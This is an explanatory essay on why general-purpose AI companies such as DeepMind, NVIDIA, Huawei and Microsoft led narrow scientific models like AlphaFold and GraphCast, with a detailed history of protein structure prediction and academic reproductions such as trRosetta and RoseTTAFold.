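# Why narrow scientific breakthroughs came from general-purpose AI laboratories

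## The six systems and the question they raise

Machine learning means fitting a computer model to examples instead of writing out its rules by hand. Since about 2020, researchers have used it to build models that each do one scientific job, such as predicting the shape of a protein, forecasting the weather or identifying crystals that should be stable. Many of the best known came from technology companies. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, built AlphaFold for proteins, GraphCast for weather and GNoME for materials. The chip maker NVIDIA built the weather model FourCastNet. Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company, built Pangu-Weather, and Microsoft built Aurora.

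Institutes specialising in biology, weather and materials had worked on the same problems for decades and supplied most of the training data, yet these companies led the papers that drew the attention. In November 2023, Axios' *The race is on to bring AI to weather forecasting* reported that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Huawei claimed to meet or beat the top-rated physics-based weather model, which belongs to a public body, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The same week, the UK Met Office announced a partnership to start developing its own AI models.

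| System | First paper | Task | Lead developer | Outside co-authors' institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 2021 | Protein structure from amino acid sequence | DeepMind | Seoul National University |
| FourCastNet | February 2022 | Global weather, up to a week ahead | NVIDIA | Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Caltech, Rice, Purdue, Michigan |
| Pangu-Weather | November 2022 | Global weather, up to a week ahead | Huawei Cloud | None |
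| GraphCast | December 2022 | Global weather, up to ten days ahead | DeepMind, with Google Research | None |
| GNoME | 2023 | Stable inorganic crystals | Google DeepMind, with Google Research | None |
| Aurora | 2024 | Weather, air pollution, ocean waves, cyclone tracks | Microsoft Research, AI for Science | Cambridge, Amsterdam, JKU Linz, National Taiwan University, Alan Turing Institute, Pennsylvania, Silurian AI |

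The last column is less uniform than the phrase "company model" suggests. Only company staff signed the papers on Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and GNoME. FourCastNet is close to a joint project, since six of the thirteen authors on *FourCastNet* (Pathak, Subramanian and colleagues, 2022) had no NVIDIA affiliation. Aurora's paper lists many universities, but most of the academics on it also held posts at Microsoft, and only three of its eighteen authors did not. Counting one paper per system can also miss partners. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021), published a week after the main AlphaFold paper, applied the model to human proteins with a team that included staff of the European Bioinformatics Institute, a public research body.

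### What makes a scientific model narrow

A narrow scientific model is built for a single scientific task. AlphaFold takes a protein's amino acid sequence, along with related sequences from other organisms, and predicts the 3D position of every atom heavier than hydrogen. GraphCast takes the state of the world's weather now and six hours ago, and predicts its state six hours ahead. Feeding each prediction back into the model extends the forecast to ten days. Neither model can do much outside its field. A chatbot, by contrast, accepts almost any text, and the same trained network can draft a letter, fix a computer program or explain a theorem.

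Aurora is closer to the boundary. In *A Foundation Model for the Earth System*, Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues (2024) borrowed the term "foundation model" from general AI, where it means a large network that developers first train on broad data and then adapt to several tasks. They trained Aurora on more than a million hours of Earth system data and adapted it to air pollution, waves, cyclone tracks and high-resolution weather. That range is wide for a forecasting model, but every task concerns the atmosphere or the ocean.

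The two kinds of model differ much less in technique than in purpose. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, hid parts of the related sequences during training and had the network fill in the gaps, a method taken from the language model BERT. FourCastNet uses a vision transformer, a design from image recognition. *ArchesWeatherGen*, a paper on a later weather model, reports that researchers usually adopt a network from computer vision and add features suited to a spherical, three-dimensional atmosphere. So a narrow model could depend on general AI research even if no AI company helped build it.

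Whatever the field, its makers need four things: training data, a network design, compute and a test of success.

The data behind these systems came largely from public science. Jumper and colleagues trained AlphaFold on the Protein Data Bank, the open archive where experimenters deposit the structures they solve. By then, experimenters had determined the structures of about 100,000 unique proteins, each of which took months to years of work. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, a commentary on a medical prize for AlphaFold, credits decades of experimental work as AlphaFold's foundation. FourCastNet, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast all used ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather by blending observations with a physical model. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, started GNoME with about 69,000 materials from the Materials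 Project, a public database of computed properties.

The network design is the arrangement of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and of the calculations that connect them. GraphCast has 36.7 million parameters and Aurora has 1.3 billion. Training uses compute to adjust the parameters until the network's outputs match the examples. An accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic of training and running neural networks. The common kinds are NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication, and the total number of FLOP in a training run measures its compute. This total is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the training time in seconds and by the operations per second that each chip performs in practice.

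Papers often report only the chips and the time. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) used 32 TPUs for about four weeks, or roughly 900 chip-days. Bodnar and colleagues ran Aurora's initial training on 32 GPUs for two and a half weeks, or about 560 chip-days. *Pangu-Weather* (Bi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) used 192 GPUs for about 15 days on each of four models, or about 11,500 chip-days in all. Chip-days can't rank the three systems by compute, as FLOP totals can, because the chips differ in speed. Pangu-Weather was trained on NVIDIA V100s, which are a generation older and considerably slower than the A100s used for Aurora.

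The test of success is the easiest ingredient for a newcomer to a field to overlook. Protein researchers have had one since 1994 in CASP, a blind contest held every two years. Entrants predict protein structures that experimenters have solved but not yet made public, so nobody can look up the answers. Weather modellers compare a forecast with what the atmosphere then did, and Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast's errors with those of ECMWF's best single forecast. Materials science has a weaker test. Merchant and colleagues checked GNoME's candidates with density functional theory, a quantum-mechanical approximation for computing a material's energy, so most of the candidates have been checked only by another calculation. Still, all three fields can measure success numerically, so a team with no standing in the discipline can enter, and specialists have to take notice if its score is good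 enough.

### How far the companies are general AI laboratories

A general-purpose AI developer here means a company whose AI work spans more than one field. DeepMind fits this definition best. Its founders set out to build artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do, and they treated science as both a use for such methods and a test of them. In *AlphaFold*, a five-year retrospective, Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025) described the protein model as a "template for how AI can accelerate all of science".

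Microsoft is a software and cloud company that also sells general AI products. Aurora came from AI for Science, a group within Microsoft's research division that is more specialised than the company as a whole.

The label fits NVIDIA and Huawei less exactly. Both train general models, but they also sell hardware and cloud services, which an impressive scientific model can help advertise. Both companies' weather models also relied on other organizations' hardware. Huawei trained Pangu-Weather on its own cloud, using NVIDIA chips. In a later paper on NVIDIA's FourCastNet, Kurth, Subramanian and colleagues (2022) reported training the model in 67.4 minutes on 3,072 GPUs of JUWELS Booster, a publicly funded supercomputer in Germany. Two of the paper's first three authors worked at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

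Domain institutes, by contrast, are university groups, public agencies and national laboratories devoted to a particular scientific field. Examples include ECMWF for weather and the European Bioinformatics Institute for biological data.

### Differential technological development

Who builds narrow models matters mainly because general AI may carry special risks. Many researchers think it does, and some of them want useful narrow systems to arrive sooner and the most powerful general ones later. The idea of steering the order in which technologies arrive is older than all six models.

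In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) argued that if a technology has large commercial potential, it is probably impossible to stop people from developing it. Some people will evade a ban, and for some technologies a single violation could be fatal. But people can influence how fast technologies are developed and, to some degree, in what order. He therefore proposed differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all any that make other technologies less hazardous. In biotechnology, that meant promoting vaccines, drugs, sensors and protective gear while delaying biological weapons. In nanotechnology, it meant deploying defences before many independent powers could acquire the means of attack.

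Bostrom included superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, among the technologies worth promoting. He wrote that it had dangers of its own, but that humanity would have to face them at some point anyway, and an early superintelligence could help with the other risks. His principle doesn't determine which technologies to promote and which to delay, and many people who use it now would delay superintelligence.

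Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, brought the idea into the academic literature on technology governance. In their account, a government or funder looks across a portfolio of technologies and asks whether changing their relative timing would reduce a specific risk. It might delay or halt a technology that increases the risk, or advance one of three kinds that lower it: defensive technologies, safety technologies, and substitutes that do the same job with less danger. Their model case is climate policy, where governments have pushed low-emission energy ahead of more polluting sources. In the first version of the abstract, they called the approach "a responsible innovation principle" (*Differential technology development*, 2022). In the revised version, they call it one lens among others, to be followed by a fuller weighing of the options.

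Sandbrink and colleagues attach two conditions. Someone must be able to foresee or identify what a technology will do, and someone must be able to change its timing relative to the others. They conclude that both are "sometimes viable". Narrow scientific models meet the first condition fairly well, since a cyclone forecast has a known use and few obvious abuses. Protein models are a harder case, because knowledge that helps design drugs might also help someone design a toxin. The six systems raise a question about the second condition. Selective advancement means speeding up chosen beneficial technologies without speeding up riskier ones to the same degree. If narrow progress depends on general-purpose AI developers, can anyone advance it selectively? Slowing those companies might also slow the next AlphaFold, and paying them to build it might strengthen their general work.

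### Five candidate explanations

The answer depends on why the companies led. A government can buy chips and, with more difficulty, hire people or set up a new kind of team, but it has much less power over what a company finds worth doing. There are five possible explanations. More than one may be true, but they lead to different expectations.

Talent is the most familiar explanation. Companies employ many of the people who know how to train large networks, and a laboratory with a wide remit can move them from field to field. Alexander Pritzel and Oriol Vinyals, for instance, co-wrote both the AlphaFold and GraphCast papers. If this explanation is right, an institute that hired such people away from a company should catch up as the company falls behind, regardless of the computers each owns.

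If compute was decisive, the training runs should have needed more computing power than universities and public agencies could buy or reserve at the time. The companies' lead should also be longest where training costs most, and it should shrink once public bodies get enough accelerators.

A third possibility is engineering practice, the way companies organise the work. A company can keep salaried researchers and software engineers on one target for years, with shared code, and they don't each need to produce a separate thesis or paper. If this is the reason, academic groups would struggle for some time to match a company's model, even with the published method and enough chips. A non-profit team that worked the same way should do about as well as a company.

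Another possible explanation is motive. Hassabis and colleagues call AlphaFold 2 their "first major proof point" that AI can advance science, and such proof is more valuable to an AI company than to a structural biology department. A weather service, by contrast, has to deliver tomorrow's forecast reliably. If motive explains the pattern, companies should favour famous problems with public rankings, and lose interest once they have won or their commercial priorities change. Institutes should follow quickly once someone shows that an approach can work, because they already had the ability and lacked only a reason to take the risk.

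The remaining candidate explanation is selective attention, in which case the pattern itself may not be real. The six systems are not a random sample of scientific AI, and they are well known partly because companies have press offices. If this explanation is right, a survey of everything published on proteins, weather and materials should find many good models from universities and public agencies, some of them earlier than the famous ones. It should also find collaborations that people remember under a company's name. One example is NeuralGCM, a weather and climate model that Google researchers developed with co-authors at ECMWF, MIT and Harvard (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2024, *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate*).

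## AlphaFold: protein structure prediction at DeepMind

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a 3D shape, and this shape largely determines what the protein does. Experimenters can find the shape with X-ray crystallography and similar methods, but Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues noted in 2021 that decades of such work had covered only 17% of the residues in human proteins. Sequences are far cheaper to obtain, and databases hold billions of them, so researchers had tried for about fifty years to calculate shape from sequence. By the time DeepMind joined them, they had assembled the data, agreed on a test and worked out where to find the most useful information.

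### What academic groups had built

DeepMind trained AlphaFold on protein structures from the Protein Data Bank. The database is open, so a newcomer to the field could use the same structures as laboratories that had studied proteins for decades.

The test was CASP13, the 2018 round of CASP, in which 98 groups could submit up to five predictions for each of 84 sequences. The assessors divided the proteins into 104 domains, the parts of a chain that fold more or less independently, and sorted them by difficulty. For template-based targets, entrants could adapt the known structure of a protein with a similar sequence. Free-modelling targets had no such template, so they showed most clearly whether anyone could predict a protein's shape from its sequence.

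Mohammed AlQuraishi, an academic who competed in that round, assessed DeepMind's two entries at length in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) and *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020). In the second, he gives a rough guide to GDT_TS, which scores how closely a prediction matches the experimental structure from 0 to 100. A random prediction gets about 20, one that gets the chain's gross shape right about 50, and one with an accurate overall shape about 70. A score above 90 requires the small details to be right too. For about ten years before 2012, the best free-modelling scores barely changed.

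### How an alignment reveals contacts

Evolutionary data ended the stagnation. Suppose two residues lie far apart along the chain but touch in the folded protein. A mutation that makes one bulkier may spoil the fit, and a second mutation that makes the other smaller can restore it. Organisms with both changes do better than those with only one, so over millions of years the two positions tend to change together.

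To find such pairs, researchers collect versions of a protein from many organisms and line them up in a multiple sequence alignment, with a row for each sequence and a column for each position. Then they look for columns that vary together. A strong link between columns 12 and 80 suggests that residues 12 and 80 are close together in the folded protein. By the usual definition, two residues are in contact if a particular carbon atom in one is within 8 ångströms of its counterpart in the other. (An ångström, or Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.) If researchers know enough contacts, well spread along the chain, they can rule out nearly every shape except the right one.

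Three groups had proposed this independently in the mid-1990s, among them that of the biologist Chris Sander, according to *2016 ISCB Overton Prize awarded to Debora Marks*. The early attempts relied on simple measures of correlation. One such measure is mutual information, which compares how often two amino acids a and b occur together at positions i and j with how often they would if the positions were independent:

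MI(i, j) = Σ fᵢⱼ(a, b) ln [ fᵢⱼ(a, b) / ( fᵢ(a) fⱼ(b) ) ]

Here f is a frequency in the alignment, and the sum runs over all pairs of amino acids. If residue X touches Y and Y touches Z, then X and Z will vary together even if they are far apart. Mutual information is computed for each pair of positions separately, so it can't separate these indirect correlations from direct ones.

Marks, Colwell and colleagues (2011), in *Protein 3D Structure Computed from Evolutionary Sequence Variation*, a paper on which Sander was the senior author, fitted a single statistical model to the whole protein family instead. The model assigns each possible sequence a probability of belonging to the family:

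P(sequence) = (1/Z) exp [ Σ eᵢⱼ(Aᵢ, Aⱼ) + Σ hᵢ(Aᵢ) ]

Aᵢ is the amino acid at position i. The terms hᵢ capture which amino acids each position favours, the couplings eᵢⱼ capture which combinations each pair favours, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Marks and colleagues required the model to reproduce the observed frequencies of single amino acids and of pairs, and otherwise to spread probability as evenly as possible. In the example above, couplings between X and Y and between Y and Z already explain why X and Z vary together, so the model needs no coupling between X and Z. The equation comes from statistical physics, where it describes interacting particles, and other researchers had been adapting it to proteins since 1999.

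The team turned the strongest couplings into limits on distance and folded 15 test proteins, 48 to 258 residues long, without using known structures as templates. The predictions came within 2.7 to 4.8 Å of the experimental structures over at least two-thirds of each protein, which was close enough to recognise the fold but well short of atomic detail. The method also needed large protein families; the alignments for the test proteins held between about 2,000 and 72,000 sequences.

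Deep learning then made smaller protein families usable. *Accurate De Novo Prediction of Protein Contact Map by Ultra-Deep Learning Model* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2017) came from Jinbo Xu's group at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, which had entered an unfinished version of the method in CASP12 in 2016. The group treated the contact map, a grid showing which residues touch, much like an image. They trained a residual network on it, a design with dozens of layers that had excelled in image-recognition contests in 2015. Because the network predicts all of a protein's contacts together, it can learn which patterns of contacts tend to occur. Its predicted contacts produced correct folds for 203 of 579 test proteins, compared with 79 for contacts from MetaPSICOV, the best predictor at CASP11 in 2014, and 62 for contacts from a pure coupling method. AlQuraishi regards this paper,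 rather than AlphaFold, as the field's closest equivalent to the 2012 image-recognition result that led computer vision researchers to adopt deep learning.

The next step was to predict how far apart residues are, not just whether they touch. Xu's group published a preprint on this a few weeks before the CASP13 results, and some competitors expected it to win. A later review, *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem*, lists three CASP13 entrants that used deep residual networks to predict distances: Xu's RaptorX-Contact, DMPfold, and AlphaFold.

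### AlphaFold 1

DeepMind's first system started from the same alignments as its rivals and used the same family of networks. Its main novelty lay in what it did with the predicted distances. Senior, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning*, describe the procedure:

1. Software searches public databases for related sequences, aligns them and fits a coupling model like the one above. This gives 484 coupling values for every pair of residues.
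2. A network 220 blocks deep takes these values, along with other features, and predicts the distance between each pair. It outputs a probability for each of 64 distance ranges between 2 and 22 Å, so it also shows how uncertain each prediction is.
3. A formula converts the probabilities into a potential, a score that is low for shapes that agree with the predictions.
4. The program describes the chain by two angles per residue and adjusts all the angles together, in small steps that lower the potential. This is gradient descent. The program repeats it from many starting points and keeps the shape with the lowest score.

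The distance part of the potential is

V = −Σ ln [ P(dᵢⱼ | sequence, alignment) / P(dᵢⱼ | length) ]

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between residues i and j in a candidate shape, and the sum runs over all pairs. The top of the fraction is the main network's prediction. The bottom, the reference distribution, comes from a smaller network that receives the protein's length but not its sequence. Dividing by it stops the potential from favouring distances merely because they are common in all proteins. Senior and colleagues added a term for the predicted angles and one from Rosetta, an academic modelling program, that keeps atoms from overlapping.

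Xu's system kept only the most likely distance for each pair. DeepMind used the probabilities of all the possible distances, which gave it a potential smooth enough for gradient descent. Until then, the most successful free-modelling programs had relied on fragment assembly, which builds up a shape by making thousands of random changes to short stretches of the chain and keeping those that improve the score.

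At CASP13, AlphaFold predicted 24 of the 43 hardest domains with high accuracy, defined as a score of at least 0.7 on a 0-to-1 scale for overall shape. The next best group managed 14. AlQuraishi estimated that the gain in mean GDT_TS was about 1.8 times the average gain per contest from 2012 to 2016. The runner-up, Yang Zhang's group, improved by almost exactly the average gain, and AlphaFold added most of another. AlQuraishi warned readers to take the comparison with a "mountainful of salt" because it rests on three contests whose targets varied in difficulty.

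The 2018 result was a large advance in a field that was already making progress. AlphaFold had the best model for only about a third of the targets. The organisers' report, *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)*, credits the round's progress to deep learning methods in general. It says that, for proteins with enough known relatives, these methods "essentially solve" the problem of predicting the overall fold of a single chain. AlQuraishi was more reserved, since most practical uses need finer detail than the overall fold.

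The training run was small enough that many university groups could have afforded it. Senior and colleagues report that training a distance network took eight GPU workers about five days, or roughly 40 GPU-days, and that the system averaged the predictions of four such networks.

### AlphaFold 2

For the 2020 contest, CASP14, DeepMind replaced this design with what Jumper and colleagues call "a completely different model". AlphaFold 1 had reduced the alignment to statistics about pairs of residues before the network received it, and a separate program then did the folding. In AlphaFold 2, a single network takes in the aligned sequences themselves, plus the structures of a few related proteins where they exist, and produces the atomic coordinates.

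Much of that network consists of attention, an operation that language models also depend on. For each item in a set, attention computes a weight for every other item, then updates the original item with a weighted mixture of the others. The network thus learns from examples how much each item should influence the others.

The first stage, the Evoformer, works on two tables. One represents the alignment, and the other has an entry for every pair of residues. The tables pass through 48 blocks. In each block, attention first mixes information within the alignment table, with weights that depend partly on the pair table. The block then uses the alignment table to update the pair table, adding evidence about which positions vary together. Earlier programs extracted this evidence once, at the start. The Evoformer extracts it repeatedly, so a developing estimate of the structure can change how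 the network processes the alignment, and the result can in turn correct the estimate.

Each block also checks the pair table for geometric consistency. If residue 10 lies 5 Å from residue 50, and residue 50 lies 5 Å from residue 90, then residues 10 and 90 can't be more than 10 Å apart. The Evoformer therefore updates each pair's entry using the entries for the other two sides of every triangle the pair forms with a third residue. DeepMind arranged these calculations so that the network could easily learn the rule, rather than imposing it as a formula.

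The second stage, the structure module, turns the tables into a shape. It treats each residue as a small rigid triangle of backbone atoms with its own position and rotation. All the triangles start at the same point, and repeated rounds of attention move and turn them into place. Jumper and colleagues deliberately left the triangles unconnected at this stage so that each could be corrected without moving the others. In a connected chain, a correction in the middle would swing everything beyond it out of position. A penalty late in training trains the network to place the ends of neighbouring residues close together, and a final physics calculation removes the remaining faults without making the structure measurably more accurate.

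DeepMind trained the two stages together, an approach called end-to-end training. Training adjusts every parameter, including those that process the alignment, to reduce an error that measures how far the predicted atoms lie from their true positions, as seen from each residue in turn. AlphaFold 1's network had learned to predict distances well, which contributes only indirectly to a good structure. Academics were the first to train end-to-end systems, with AlQuraishi's RGN and another model called NEMO, but both used much less evolutionary information and couldn't compete with the best conventional programs.

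Two further techniques raised accuracy. Recycling feeds the network's output back in as input, so that the whole network refines its first attempt. Self-distillation let the model learn from proteins whose structures nobody had determined by experiment. DeepMind used an early version of the model to predict the structures of about 356,000 such proteins, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new model from scratch on a mixture of these and experimentally determined structures. The predictions made up three-quarters of the training examples.

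To see how a prediction develops, Jumper and colleagues froze the trained network and attached a separate structure module to each of its 48 blocks. Four passes through the network gave 192 snapshots of a protein's predicted structure. For LmrP, one of the contest proteins, the network found the final shape within the first few layers. For ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19, it rearranged the pieces several times and needed nearly all its layers.

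The evolutionary data remained essential. Accuracy fell sharply for proteins with fewer than about 30 aligned sequences, while going beyond 100 added little. DeepMind drew partly on a collection of protein families covering 2.2 billion sequences, built for the purpose from public databases. Removing that collection and a second database of sequences from environmental samples lowered accuracy by 6.1 GDT points on average, and by more than 20 for a few proteins. But DeepMind released its collection, and several competing CASP teams used it, so exclusive data can't explain the company's lead.

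Each training run used 128 cores of Google's third-generation TPUs for about 11 days, with a week of main training and four days of refinement. At two cores per chip, that is about 700 chip-days, the same order of magnitude as GraphCast. DeepMind used five trained models at the contest, so the total was higher, but at most about five times as high, plus the compute for the early model used in self-distillation. Before the paper appeared, AlQuraishi thought the training compute was large by academic standards but unsurprising for such a problem.

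He was more puzzled by how much computing the predictions required. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had said that each protein took 5 to 40 GPUs for hours to days. According to the later paper, the network had processed each protein repeatedly during the contest, with different samples of the alignment, and the team found afterwards that this barely improved the predictions. Without the repetition, one model needs about a minute on a single GPU for a protein of 384 residues.

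### What the 2020 scores mean

AlphaFold 2's median GDT_TS at CASP14 was 92.4, which on AlQuraishi's key means that most predictions were right down to the details. It produced the best model for 88 of 97 targets. Jumper and colleagues report a median backbone error of 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom, against 2.8 Å for the next best entrant. That measure leaves out the worst-placed 5% of each protein, and AlQuraishi gives a median of 1.6 Å on a measure that doesn't. After the 2018 contest, he had expected about 4 Å by 2022 and didn't think most predictions would get the details right until the end of the decade.

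He looked for reasons to doubt the result. The organisers measured the difficulty of the targets and found them harder than in the previous few rounds, so an easy set of proteins didn't explain it. Only five of AlphaFold 2's 93 predictions scored below 70, so the high median wasn't hiding many failures. Experimenters had determined the structures of two of those five proteins by nuclear magnetic resonance, a method often used on floppy proteins that may have no single fixed shape. The other three were parts of larger complexes, and AlphaFold 2 predicted chains one at a time.

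The organisers declared the problem solved for single protein chains, and AlQuraishi agreed, with conditions. AlphaFold 2 needed related sequences, and it gave only one structure for proteins that switch between several. It didn't predict how several proteins fit together, a task that AlphaFold 3 later took on. It also didn't show how a chain gets from its unfolded to its folded state, which is the strict meaning of "protein folding".

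### How DeepMind ran the project

Work on AlphaFold began before 2018, the year it first competed and the starting date news reports often give. In his 2020 post, AlQuraishi wrote that DeepMind had spent four years on the problem, which puts the start at about 2016. That figure is his, not the company's, but it fits the state of the system in 2018. DeepMind arrived at its first contest with trained distance networks and two complete fragment-assembly systems, which a team new to proteins is unlikely to have built in a few months.

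AlQuraishi counted about ten researchers in the group in 2018, most of them specialists in machine learning. Announcing the first AlphaFold paper in January 2020, Hassabis and colleagues described a dedicated team drawn from structural biology, physics and machine learning. That paper has 19 authors, 11 of whom also signed the 2021 paper, which has 34. The early team also had help from a specialist in the field, David Jones of University College London and the Francis Crick Institute, who co-wrote the 2020 paper. He had written an early fragment-assembly program and led the work on MetaPSICOV, the contact predictor that Xu's network later beat.

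The team was unusually willing to drop methods that worked. It began CASP13 with two fragment-assembly systems, and AlQuraishi reports that it had tried generating the fragments with a neural network. About halfway through the contest, the researchers found that plain gradient descent was enough and switched to it for most of their remaining submissions. Senior and colleagues later showed that it beat fragment assembly in every category of target, but the team abandoned the winning design too after the contest.

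### Why DeepMind, in AlQuraishi's account

After the 2018 contest, researchers argued over whether AlphaFold was a scientific insight or a feat of engineering. AlQuraishi wrote that behind the question was the hope that a rich company had just outspent everyone and that academics had nothing to regret. He credited about half of the improvement to simple ideas, mainly using a full distribution over distances and the reference distribution, and about half to careful engineering of the network.

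The split is one competitor's estimate, made before DeepMind had published its method, and the later paper supports some parts of it better than others. Removing the distance potential ruined the predictions, as AlQuraishi's account implies. Removing the reference distribution, which he believed had a large effect, reduced accuracy only slightly. Senior and colleagues also found that merging the 64 distance ranges did little harm until fewer than six remained. They attribute the accuracy of the predicted distances to many choices, from the network's depth to how they cut up and varied the training examples. This evidence suggests engineering may deserve somewhat more than half the credit.

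AlQuraishi predicted from his estimate that academic groups would soon improve substantially if the ideas were simple, and they did. Between the two contests, academics released trRosetta, which he describes as very similar to the first AlphaFold, and David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington came second in 2020. But DeepMind had built a new system by then, and its lead over second place was much wider than in the previous contest.

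He didn't think a lack of money excused the academic groups' defeat. Dozens of them, with perhaps a few hundred researchers, had worked on the problem for decades and had considerable computing power between them. He wrote that their loss to a team of about ten showed "the structural inefficiency of academic science". He blamed secrecy first. Groups guarded their methods until each CASP was over, so they learned from one another only once every two years. In 2018 Xu's group had the better distance predictions and Zhang's the better folding program. A combination might have rivalled AlphaFold, but neither group knew enough about the other's work to build it. DeepMind's researchers could share results with one another all the time.

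He also pointed out that university laboratories employed almost no well-paid research engineers, the people who make large training runs work, though industrial laboratories treat them as essential.

Compute still mattered, but more for the experiments before the final training run than for the run itself. A laboratory with enough compute to train AlphaFold 1 once might not have had enough for the experiments that led to it. AlQuraishi thought DeepMind would probably not have found its simple solution without the people and machines to try many complicated ones quickly. His own group had spent two years on networks that operate directly on atoms in 3D space, as AlphaFold 2's structure module does, and the computing demands had slowed the group down.

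He criticised the pharmaceutical industry most harshly, since it had far more to gain from protein structures than Google did. Some drug companies held private collections of crystal structures that, for certain protein families, rivalled or exceeded the Protein Data Bank. Yet they had spent almost nothing on prediction methods, because their research concentrated on individual drug programmes. He asked readers to imagine technology companies ignoring image recognition until a drug company won the field's main contest. If he is right, expertise, data and a commercial interest weren't enough to produce AlphaFold, because no drug company had taken on the general problem of predicting structures.

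By 2020, after a far larger victory, AlQuraishi gave the most credit to the individual members of the team. He thought a different group within DeepMind would probably have achieved something different. He ranked organisation second, above resources. DeepMind's researchers had little administrative work and stayed in the same job for years, whereas university laboratories train students who leave once they have become skilled. The team also shared credit, listing 18 joint first authors on its CASP14 abstract. University scientists would find that hard to accept because they need a personal record of achievement. AlQuraishi called this way of working "fast and focused" research and suggested that funders try it on other problems, including some in climate science.

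He thought the approach suited only certain problems. He observed that DeepMind puts its large teams on projects that will attract wide attention, have a clear measure of success, can be solved with machine learning, and come with plenty of representative data. Protein structure prediction met all four conditions and even had a public ranking every two years. He expected the approach to have little advantage in most of biology, where the hard part is deciding what to ask.

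DeepMind's speed also left other researchers with less to learn from. If several laboratories had reached the answer over ten years, they would have published many partial ideas, some of them useful for other problems. DeepMind published one polished result and kept its failed attempts private. In 2018 its researchers explained enough at the conference for many groups to reproduce their results straight away. But in 2020 they gave a talk that, in AlQuraishi's words, "barely resembled a methods talk", and other researchers had to guess at the design until the paper came out in July 2021, a year after the contest had closed.

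## How academic laboratories reproduced AlphaFold

A university group built a competitor to AlphaFold 2 before DeepMind had published its paper, working from the outline DeepMind gave at a conference. The group published its model on 15 July 2021, the same day the AlphaFold 2 paper came out. Academics had already built competitors to the first AlphaFold, and universities and companies later built competitors to the third.

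These reproductions test how exclusive DeepMind's advantage was. If that advantage depended on chips or staff that hardly anyone else could get, the reproductions should have been late or poor, or built by other large companies. If DeepMind mainly knew something that its rivals didn't, they should have caught up soon after learning it.

### trRosetta

David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington built trRosetta with Jianyi Yang of Nankai University. According to Yang Lab's *trRosetta News*, the public server opened on 1 August 2019, eight months after DeepMind had explained AlphaFold 1 at the CASP13 conference. The trRosetta paper appeared on 2 January 2020, the same month as DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold 1.

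Yang, Anishchenko and colleagues (2020) introduced trRosetta in *Improved protein structure prediction using predicted interresidue orientations*. It kept AlphaFold 1's plan of predicting the distances between residues and then finding a shape that fits them, but it also predicts five angles for each pair of residues, which describe how the two are turned relative to each other. Together, the distance and the angles fix the relative position of the two residues' backbones, so fewer wrong shapes can fit the predictions.

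The team tested trRosetta on 31 free-modelling domains from CASP13, using the TM-score, which rates how well a protein's predicted overall shape matches its real one on a scale from 0 to 1. trRosetta averaged 0.625, against 0.587 for AlphaFold 1 and 0.491 for the best automated server. A basic version that predicted only distances scored 0.537, so a simple imitation of AlphaFold 1 would have scored lower than the original. Using distances from the full network raised the score to 0.592, and adding the predicted angles raised it to 0.625.

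AlphaFold 1 made its predictions blind, whereas Yang and colleagues ran their test after the structures were public. They also searched newer sequence databases, and warned that this might exaggerate their lead over the CASP13 entrants. In the blind test at CASP14, Baker's laboratory used trRosetta and finished second behind AlphaFold 2.

Training trRosetta took little computing. Yang and colleagues trained each of its five networks for about nine days on one NVIDIA Titan RTX, a card for desktop workstations. The total was about 45 GPU-days, compared with about 160 for AlphaFold 1's four distance networks. The GPUs may have differed in speed, but Du (2021), in a guide to the trRosetta server, also describes trRosetta as needing fewer computing resources. Chinese and American public grants paid for most of the work, with some money from the Schmidt Family Foundation.

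Yang and colleagues also played down their own skill, citing a "relative lack of expertise with deep learning in our laboratory" and crediting modern software packages, including TensorFlow, which Google had released for free. They thought choosing a suitable problem and dataset had become harder than building the model. So a laboratory could match AlphaFold 1 without a staff of machine-learning specialists, though it used a general AI developer's tools.

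### RoseTTAFold

AlphaFold 2 was harder to copy because DeepMind's 2020 talk left out many details. In *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021) list five features of the system that they took from the talk, including the use of raw alignments, attention and end-to-end training. Baker's laboratory, which also led this work, then tried many ways of combining them.

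The researchers' first success was a network with two tracks, one for the alignment and one for the distances between residues, which did considerably better than trRosetta. They then added a third track for the 3D coordinates of the backbone and let information pass among all three. AlphaFold 2 computes the coordinates only after it has finished processing the alignment and the residue pairs, so the new model, RoseTTAFold, used some of the same ideas in a different design.

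By 15 May 2021, less than six months after the talk, RoseTTAFold was competing in CAMEO, which continuously tests prediction servers on structures that aren't yet public. Over the next five weeks it outperformed every other CAMEO server on 69 medium and hard proteins. On the CASP14 proteins it clearly beat that contest's runner-up but fell short of AlphaFold 2.

Baek and colleagues suggested three reasons why their model was less accurate than AlphaFold. Their hardware limited the size of the models they could explore, DeepMind's design or training objective might be better, and DeepMind had used far more computing for each prediction. But DeepMind reported that the extra computing had barely helped, which weakens the third explanation.

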